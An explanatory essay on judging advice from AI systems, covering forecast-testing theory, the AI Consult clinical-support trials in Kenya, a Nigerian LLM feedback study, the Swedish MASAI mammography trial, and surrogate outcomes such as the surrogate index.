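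Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass not only calibration tests but any test that never fails a forecaster who states the true probabilities. The proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. If the forecaster knew the true odds of the weather, they could announce those odds and pass. The minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, then implies that some way of randomising forecasts passes whatever the weather. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, found that tests without this weakness exist, but they must use predictions that depend on data nobody has yet, such as what the forecaster would say next Friday if it rained every day until then.

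Comparing two forecasters is much easier than passing or failing one. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple test can find which of two experts knows the true probabilities, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one expert gave to the observed outcomes divided by the probability the other gave to them. Suppose one forecaster says 80% every day and the other says 50%, and it rains on 20 of 25 days. The ratio is 1.6²⁰ × 0.4⁵, or about 124 to 1 in favour of the first. Kavaler and Smorodinsky explain that the test can fail to identify the informed expert only if the two experts' forecasts are close, in which case it matters little which one people follow.

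Good calibration alone is weak evidence that an AI system knows anything. Beating another forecaster on the same questions is much stronger evidence, but the guarantee behind that comparison holds only if one of the two knows the true probabilities, which is rarely the case in practice. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) covers the case where no forecaster knows them. It presents a test that several false experts cannot all manipulate at once, though some true experts also fail it.

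Probability forecasts would also help Babichenko's voters. If both sides also had to forecast the result of whatever the government does, the side with the smaller average squared error would be the better informed. Voters could then tell apart the two worlds in the first table. The accepted projects succeed 80% of the time in both, but the opposition would have forecast 80% in world A and only 60% in world B.

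This remedy assumes that both sides draw the right conclusions from what they know. An opposition could forecast 80% for the accepted projects and choose at random between 0% and 80% for each rejected one. Its record would match that of the well-informed opposition in world A, but its advice on disputed projects would be worthless.

### A person and an AI as the two sides

Babichenko's paper is about governments and does not discuss AI, so any lesson for the accountant is an extrapolation. She is the decision-maker and the AI is the adviser. The case with two honest sides fits best, because neither of them is trying to win a contest, or at least she isn't. In that case, it is hard to learn from experience. She remembers how likely she thought each option was to work, which an outside observer does not know, but this may not help her. The government's own estimates are 40%, 40% and 80% in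 both worlds, so even remembering them perfectly would not help it decide whether to start listening.

The model also assumes that one side knows everything the other does, which is seldom true of a person and an AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and let some of them consult a chatbot. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant seems to have held something back on purpose, to test the chatbot's suggestions against it. The chatbots, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are old by now, and newer ones may ask better questions, but they still can't use information that people don't give them.

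When the AI and the human each know something the other doesn't, it is more useful to ask how much each would gain from the other than which is better informed, since the second question may have no answer. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a measure of this gain: how much expected payoff could improve if a new signal were added to the information already in an agent's decisions. Researchers can calculate both what the AI adds to the human's decisions and what the human adds to the AI's. If both numbers are large, neither side should simply defer to the other. But the calculation requires a model of how the signals relate to results, which the accountant lacks.

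### Writing the advice down first

All of these tests require the observer to know what each side said before the result came in, and people's memories are not reliable enough for that. In Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), participants estimated the chances of outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their estimates. According to Bernstein et al. (2016), people who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely remembered, after it took place, that they had thought it likely. An accountant who is happy in her new job may similarly remember always having been sure about it.

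She may also forget which ideas were hers. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes alone. A week later, they asked where each idea had come from. When people had come up with an idea with the chatbot but written the sentence alone, their odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when they had done both alone. A drop in odds of that size would take someone from being right 95% of the time to being right about 49% of the time. Someone who thinks over an AI's suggestion for a few days before acting on it mixes the AI's work with their own in a similar way. Choosing a job is more memorable than a brainstorming exercise, but people have to remember it for much longer than a week.

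A saved chat preserves what the AI recommended, but not what the accountant would have done without asking. To have a usable record, she would need to write down her own choice before opening the chat, with a probability of a good result for each option, and then get the AI's choice and probabilities without revealing hers. This also brings her closer to the case in which both sides commit at once.

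Hospitals already run silent trials, in which an AI system works in the background without influencing treatment. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* reports one for HemaGuide, which recommends treatment for blood cancers. HemaGuide processed each case the day before the hospital's specialists met, and they decided without seeing its output. Over a month, its recommendations agreed with theirs in 53 of 64 cases.

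The trial shows what the system would have advised, and nobody can later adjust that advice to fit the result. But agreement doesn't establish accuracy, and in the 11 disagreements the result of following HemaGuide's recommendation is unknown. Even if somebody could determine who was right each time, collecting the 194 disagreements needed to detect an adviser who is right in 60% of them would take about 18 months at the trial's rate.

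Babichenko points out that the difficulty disappears if the two sides take turns deciding. Whoever gets better results is better informed, and both have a strong incentive to choose well. People could try this with an AI on small, frequent decisions, such as which of two customers a salesperson should call first. When the two disagree, a coin flip should decide whose choice to follow, because otherwise the salesperson will hand over only the calls they have no strong view about. If the salesperson's picks lead to a sale 50% of the time and the AI's 55%, it would take about 3,130 disagreements to show the difference by the usual statistical standards. A large sales team could get through that many fairly quickly.

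## AI Consult in Kenya and ratings by experts

When nobody can wait for outcomes or compare them, evaluators usually ask experts whether a decision was good. AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes in a Kenyan clinic network, is a useful test of this method because in 2025 researchers evaluated it by both expert ratings and patient outcomes. Physicians who read the notes found fewer errors when clinicians had the tool, but researchers could not show in a randomised trial that patients did any better.

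### How the tool checks a visit

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how AI Consult follows the officer's typing. Each time the officer finishes one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication), the record system sends everything written so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The instructions sent with it include Kenyan guidelines and examples of what should trigger each kind of alert. The model returns a reason, a suggested action and one of three colours:

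- Green appears as a tick and means no concerns.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

The officer makes every decision. In one case, a two-year-old was vomiting and a blood test showed anaemia, but the officer diagnosed only tonsillitis. A red alert flagged the anaemia, and the officer added it to the diagnosis.

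An earlier version, from 2024, gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Both 2025 studies used the automatic version. The first ran on a GPT-4o release from August 2024, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), and the second on the May 2025 release. The studies differed more in how hard Penda pushed its officers to act on the alerts.

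### Fewer errors, according to raters

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda and OpenAI, report on 39,849 visits. (The two groups in their tables total 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits.) OpenAI paid for the study and chose the raters, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya.

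The raters scored a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read the notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan, and marked each part of the visit on a five-point scale, where 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. They did not know which officers had the tool or that the study was about AI. The table covers March and April, after officers had a month to get used to the tool.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | 95% interval | Visits per error avoided |
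|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 14 |

Only 36 of the 57 officers with the tool answered a survey. All 36 said the tool improved the care they gave, and 75% of them called the improvement substantial.

These figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and fewer than four in ten patients answered. Either the raters were strict or most errors in primary care do no harm within a week, and probably both are true to some extent.

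The raters also disagreed with each other a lot. Two physicians independently scored 1,387 of the visits, and Korom and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For treatment errors, kappa was 0.22. If raters find an error in about half of all visits, two people guessing would agree 50% of the time, and a kappa of 0.22 means that pairs of raters agreed about 61% of the time. This is low agreement, but random disagreement affects both groups alike, so it tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

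A bias that the raters share is more dangerous. By the end of the study, officers with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for officers without it. A rater who takes a full note as a sign of careful medicine will find fewer errors in it. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% fall in treatment errors and o3's showed 19.1%, both larger than the 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people work to improve it. Officers had spent weeks adjusting their notes until one OpenAI model stopped flagging problems, so other OpenAI models might well rate those notes favorably.

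### What happened to the patients

A randomised trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and had usable results for 9,347. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI provided computing credits but had no part in the analysis.

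The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant any of the following:

- a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms
- an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency care
- a safety problem, such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed each reported event, without seeing the officer's group or anything the tool had written, and a third settled disagreements. The outcome still relied on expert judgement, but the experts judged events that had happened to patients.

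The same panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits, also without knowing who had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% interval 1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the notes (1.24 to 2.27). Different raters therefore confirmed the first study's main finding.

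Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). If we ignore clustering, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 points in the tool's favour to 0.7 points against it. But after adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported this odds ratio as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

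The two results can point in opposite directions because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool and 9% of those seen without it. For the Pipeline clinic the figures were 2% and 13%. This invented example with two clinics shows what that can do:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 18 of 600 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
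| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

The tool did better at each clinic but worse overall, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate, though it depends more on the statistical model. It corresponds to about 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues write that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", but this is too strong a claim for that range, which suggests a small benefit without establishing one.

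### How many patients a trial would need

The first study's ratings give an idea of how large a benefit to expect. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 12.7% of them, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Some patients get worse whatever the clinician does, so a fall to 1.8% is a reasonable guess. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection, the number of patients needed in each group is

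n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.018 × 0.982) / (0.020 − 0.018)² ≈ 73,000

That makes 146,000 in all, close to the 139,000 that Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, gave NPR. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial assuming the tool would halve failures, from 2% to 1%, which was very optimistic. The trial would probably have missed the benefit even if the raters in the first study had been entirely right.

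Clustering makes this much worse, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. If each officer sees m patients and ρ is the correlation between their results, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Agweyu and colleagues assumed a factor of 1.5 with 90 patients per officer, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. The trial would then need 219,000 patients and over 2,400 officers. Giving the same 103 officers more patients would not work, because their patients could never provide more information than about 18,000 independent patients (103 divided by ρ). The trial would need at least 820 officers, however many patients each one sees, and Penda has little more than 100.

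Randomly switching the tool on or off for each visit would avoid most of this problem. Penda has 400,000 visits a year, so 146,000 would take less than five months if every patient agreed to take part. Agweyu and colleagues rejected this design because officers would apply what they had learned from the tool in visits without it. Their worry is justified, because in the first study the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool but hardly changed in the group where the tool ran silently.

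The same learning may have weakened the trial itself. If the researchers assigned officers to two new groups for the trial, about half of those working without the tool had probably just used it for eleven weeks.

### Other reasons the patients might not have benefited

The small sample is enough to explain the result, but another possible reason is that most illnesses seen in primary care pass anyway. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes very little. If he is right, the benefit should be concentrated among patients who need treatment to recover. Researchers could check this by limiting a trial to people who arrive with worrying vital signs. Such a trial would also need fewer patients, since failures would be more common.

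Fourteen days may also be too short. Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about the baby's heart rate led Njeri to listen to the heart, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. If Njeri had sent the baby home, the cold might have cleared up within two weeks and the visit would have counted as a success.

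Following patients for a year would capture cases like this, but there is already some evidence that the tool was not helping officers find many slow diseases. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they checked with the tool and 5.5% of those they checked without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.85, 0.67 to 1.08).

Officers also ignored some of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts in the trial and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered their response unjustified 72% of the time. In the first study, Penda told officers how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues. The fall in treatment errors was 4.3% before this coaching began and 12.7% afterwards, but the trial added no such incentives.

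Comparing patients whose officers followed the alerts with those whose officers didn't would be misleading, because officers may pay more attention when someone looks seriously ill. Randomising the coaching would be a fair test, although an officer under pressure to clear red alerts can clear them either by giving better care or by writing a better note.

### Whether raters reward care that looks right

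The remaining explanation is the most worrying for anyone who relies on ratings. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested it at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which. For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also compared the plans on paper.

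| Raters | Patients | Plans with an error before feedback | Change after feedback (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who examined the patients | 450 | 64% | −0.9 | −4.0 to +2.2 |
| The same physicians, selected patients | 59 | 93% | −3.6 | −13.0 to +5.8 |
| Academic physicians, same selected patients | 59 | 63% | −15.8 | −24.4 to −7.2 |

People who had only paperwork saw a large improvement, while those who had met the patients saw almost none. The health workers reported that the model helped them give better care in 95% of visits, which suggests that the Kenyan officers' approval is also weak evidence.

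Laboratory test data, which don't depend on how well a plan is written, support the on-site physicians' judgments. After feedback, health workers ordered anaemia tests for 14.5% of patients instead of 9.1%, but the share of patients who had anaemia but were not tested for it barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.8%. Health workers also ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests and more unnecessary tests for urinary infections.

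The academic physicians were not necessarily fooled, since they had the examining physician's notes and the test results. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom they valued extra treatment more highly, and they may have been right about the long-term risks. Chance could also account for part of the gap, because there were only 59 patients, chosen because the first ratings were extreme or had changed a lot. Still, the result is a good reason to discount the Kenyan ratings somewhat.

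A cheap experiment would help to measure how much raters' scores for treatment depend on how the notes are written. Researchers could take notes by clinical officers working without AI Consult, have an AI rewrite them more fully without adding any facts or changing the tests, diagnosis or treatment, and give raters one version or the other. Any rise in the treatment ratings for the rewritten notes would be due to the writing, since the treatment would be the same.

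### Expert agreement as ground truth

This problem also arose with AI tools that came before chatbots. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes an 11-month study in 2019 of managers at a large American hospital who were assessing five AI tools for reading medical images. All five had high reported accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations in the hospital's own pilot studies. One manager complained that a tool for outlining brain tumours had included half the scalp.

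The managers eventually looked at where the labels came from. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) describes a breast cancer tool that had outperformed every radiologist in its developers' test. A panel of radiologists had provided the correct answers for that test, each looking at a single mammogram. In practice, radiologists also compare earlier images, consider the patient's history and order more scans, and the best check on their diagnosis is a biopsy or years of follow-up. A tool that matched the panel perfectly would repeat all the panel's mistakes.

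Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as the difference between experts' know-what, the conclusions they write down, and their know-how, how they reach them. Penda's raters were in a similar position to the panel, since they could see what an officer had written but could not examine the patient. The hospital's pilots had a similar weakness, because they too relied largely on radiologists' opinions. Radiologists could be sure that half a scalp was not a tumour, but when a tool disagreed with them about the age of a child's bones, either could have been right.

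### When the rating is the better measure

Still, a rating can be better evidence than an outcome that depends mostly on chance. By the formula used above, detecting a fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49% takes about 610 rated visits in each group, roughly a hundredth of the number needed to detect the corresponding fall in treatment failures. A single patient's outcome is even weaker evidence. During the first month of the first study, an infant came to a Penda clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. The officer may never have seen the alerts, and the infant died. Nobody can know whether oxygen would have saved the infant, but it was the right treatment to give, and would have been even if the infant had received it and still died.

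Outcomes can also look better after a mistake. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere when a rater judged that they had been given inappropriate medicine, compared with 12.3% when the rater judged all their medicine appropriate. Someone with a cold may be happier with a needless antibiotic than with advice to rest. A clinic that judged its officers by how many patients went elsewhere would encourage them to prescribe more.

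The rating is the better measure when good evidence shows that the treatment works and the rater has enough facts to tell whether the patient should get it. Giving oxygen to an infant with low oxygen levels meets both conditions. The blood pressure cases in Nigeria are less clear, because the raters disagreed about how much the extra treatment would help.

The accountant's question fits the first condition poorly. A panel of career advisers could rate the AI's answer, and they might agree with each other. But without evidence that people do better when they follow advice such panels approve of, she could only learn from a high rating that the AI advises much as a professional would, which would be useful if she was about to pay a career adviser.

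## Breast screening in Sweden and early signs of late outcomes

Expert ratings come quickly but record only opinions, and final outcomes can take decades. Early events that anyone can count often occur between the two. Breast screening is meant to prevent deaths, and a trial may need ten years or more to show whether it does. But a hospital knows within weeks how many cancers its radiologists found, and within about two years how many were diagnosed after a clear result. In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support, and reported these early results in stages between 2023 and 2026.

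### How the AI divided the reading

In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists looked at the marks after first reading the images without them.

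Radiologists could see the program's risk scores and made every decision to call a woman back for more tests. The researchers wanted the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. They told radiologists to recall everyone in the riskiest 1% except obvious false positives. The radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women the program flagged as being in this group, and 136 of those 189 had cancer.

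The table covers the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, apart from 306 whose images the program could not score.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists reading | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 |

The scores may sort women very well, since 7% of the women had 85% of the cancers found. But a radiologist who knows that an image has a low score may look at it less carefully. The six cancers found among 30,464 women could mean that few of them had cancer or that radiologists missed some, and the table doesn't show which.

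### Three reports in three years

The first report, in August 2023, was a safety check. The researchers could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it was 6.1. Radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings, which Lång and colleagues estimate would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

The second report, in 2025, covered all the women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives that report's figures. The third report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), counted interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due.

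| Report | Measure | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Readings | 46,345 | 83,231 | 0.56 |
| 2023 | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| 2025 | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| 2026 | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

By 2025, radiologists had clearly found more cancers with the AI, and the increase was very unlikely to be due to chance. It was less clear whether finding more cancers benefited the women.

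### Why finding more cancers is ambiguous

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and finding one is called overdiagnosis. As King's College London's *Risk of overdiagnosis low for breast cancer screening* (2022) explains, doctors can't tell at the time which tumours are harmless, so they offer everyone treatment. If the extra tumours an AI system found were all harmless, its detection rate would be impressive, but the extra patients would go through treatment without benefit.

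There was some reason to worry about this in 2023, because 22 of the 41 extra cancers in the AI group were in situ. These cancers had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never do. The full results were more reassuring, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes this as a sign of real benefit. It probably is, though an invasive tumour can grow too slowly to cause harm.

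Estimates of overdiagnosis vary widely. An independent British panel put it at 19% of the breast cancers diagnosed in women invited for screening, or 129 per 10,000 women, according to AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening*. The 2022 study that King's College London describes found little, if any, overdiagnosis in England. The length of follow-up may explain part of the difference. In Queen Mary University of London's *Benefits of NHS Breast Screening Programme outweigh the small risk of overdiagnosis*, one of the lead researchers said that nearly 1% of screened women would have seemed overdiagnosed if follow-up had stopped at age 70. Seven more years of follow-up showed that screening had simply found three-quarters of those excess cancers early. It can therefore take years to learn whether an early measure was misleading.

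### What interval cancers add

Interval cancers are a better early sign because overdiagnosis can't reduce their number. A tumour that would never have caused symptoms would not have become an interval cancer, so finding it at screening doesn't prevent one. Interval cancers also tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, so better reading could plausibly catch some of them earlier.

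Detecting more cancers at screening does not guarantee fewer interval cancers. Tomosynthesis, a more elaborate form of breast X-ray, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but Lång and colleagues note that researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

In MASAI, women screened with the AI had 82 interval cancers and those screened without it had 93. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with the AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group would have had only about 17 interval cancers. Interval cancers fell by only 11, so, apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would have been found at the next screening, later still, or never. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish these possibilities, because if the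 AI mostly found tumours early, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). That seems to settle the matter, but sensitivity is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Overdiagnosed tumours count as cancers found, so they raise sensitivity too. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with the AI would still have been 338 / 431, or 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detection, which was already ambiguous.

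### Is the 12% reduction real?

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported the trial's final results under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases", with 12% fewer interval cancers. Women in the AI group did have fewer, but the trial does not establish that the AI caused the reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute reduction as 0.21 per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

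Several dangerous types of interval cancer were less common with AI. The largest relative gap was in aggressive subtypes, with 43 cases with AI and 59 without, but an ordinary 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.49 to 1.08, which includes no difference. Confirming a 12% reduction would take more than 1.1 million women by the formula used for the Kenyan trial, about eleven times as many as took part.

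MASAI mainly tested non-inferiority, which means that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account how much reading the AI could save. The upper limit of 18% is inside that margin, but by a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed it outside.

The trial establishes that, with the AI, radiologists can do 44% less reading without a large rise in missed cancers. That gives a hospital short of radiologists good reason to use it. A woman choosing between two clinics doesn't benefit from the saved work in the same way, so the trial gives her only a weak reason to prefer the one with AI.

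None of the three reports measured deaths, as Sánchez points out. Finding a cancer two years earlier saves a life only if treatment works better at that stage. By the time researchers can count deaths, hospitals will presumably have replaced the version of Transpara used in the trial. Lång and colleagues plan to store the mammograms so that researchers can run newer versions on them and compare the results with what happened to the women. The comparison should work well for interval cancers that a new version flags, but it will work less well when a new version flags a woman whom nobody recalled and who stayed healthy, because she may have had a harmless tumour or none at all.

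### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

Cancers found and interval cancers are both surrogate outcomes, early measurements that researchers use to predict the effect on a later outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated what a perfect surrogate requires. Once you know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a person received must tell you nothing more about the final outcome. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the final outcome, the condition is

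P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Detection probably fails this test. Suppose screening finds cancer in two women, one screened with the AI and one without. If some of the extra cancers found with the AI are harmless, the first woman is less likely to die of hers. Knowing which group a woman was in therefore helps predict her risk of dying, even when we already know that her cancer was found at screening.

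The best-known failure of a surrogate is in heart medicine. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It randomised patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug, so judged by the surrogate, the drugs were working. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

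If Prentice's condition had held, the patients with fewer extra beats would have died less often. The extra beats did predict death, but largely because they were a sign of a damaged heart, which the drugs did not repair. The drugs could also cause fatal rhythms. A surrogate can therefore predict an outcome well in ordinary patients and still be a poor guide to a treatment's effect, much as an accurate conditional forecast can be bad advice.

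### Combining several early measures

A single surrogate seldom captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several. Their method needs two sets of data: a new trial in which the late outcome is still unknown, and older records of people whose early measures and late outcome are both known. It has three steps:

1. In the older data, estimate the average late outcome for people with each combination of early measures s. This is the surrogate index, μ(s) = E[Y | S = s].
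2. Calculate the index for everyone in the new trial from their early measures.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's.

In practice, the researchers also take account of background facts such as age and past earnings.

Suppose a trial gives a random half of its participants access to an AI career adviser. The late outcome is how people rate their working lives after ten years, on a scale from 0 to 10. In older data on similar people, each extra point of job satisfaction after one year is associated with a ten-year rating 0.4 points higher, and each extra $1,000 of annual pay with a rating 0.05 points higher. The table shows invented first-year results.

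| Early measure | With the AI | Without the AI | Difference | Weight | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction (0–10) | 6.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 | 0.4 | +0.20 |
| Pay ($1,000 a year) | 64 | 60 | +4 | 0.05 | +0.20 |
| Total | | | | | +0.40 |

The index predicts that access to the AI will raise the ten-year rating by 0.4 points, nine years before anyone can check.

This prediction is right only if three assumptions hold. The first is that chance alone decided who got the AI, which is true by design. The second is Prentice's condition, applied to the early measures together. The third, which Athey and colleagues call comparability, is that people with the same early measures have the same average late outcomes in the older data as in the new trial.

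Now suppose the AI tends to recommend well-paid jobs in which people learn little. They are happy after a year, but by the tenth year their narrow skills have lowered their ratings by 0.6 points on average. The true effect is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the AI did harm. But the index still predicts a gain of 0.4, and a larger trial would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Athey and colleagues prove that nobody could detect this error from the two datasets alone, because no one in either dataset has both a known treatment and a known late outcome. An evaluator can only assume a limit on the missing effect. If that effect is at most 0.3 points in either direction, the true effect in this example is between 0.1 and 0.7.

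Using more early measures makes it less likely that a treatment affects the late outcome in a way none of them captures. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which gets many clicks from people who have no interest in the product. The advertisement would look successful if judged only by clicks, and also measuring time spent on the seller's website would give a less misleading result. An evaluator of career advice could similarly ask what people learned in the past year as well as how satisfied they are.

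### How well the index has worked

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California, where the late outcome was already known. In a randomised trial in Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers tried to predict that result without using it, from early results in Riverside and older data on 13,725 people from three other places.

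| Months of early results | Prediction from the index (points) | Average effect so far (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| 12 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| 18 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 36 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

After 18 months the index was nearly right. Assuming that the early effect would last would have given almost twice the true figure, because the gains faded. This accuracy is more impressive because the people in Riverside differed considerably from those elsewhere, and the Riverside programme pushed people to take any job while the other sites emphasised training more.

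But the index was badly wrong after three months, and only the nine-year results showed that 18 months was long enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indexes that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that a new job-training trial could use one that had worked for similar programmes.

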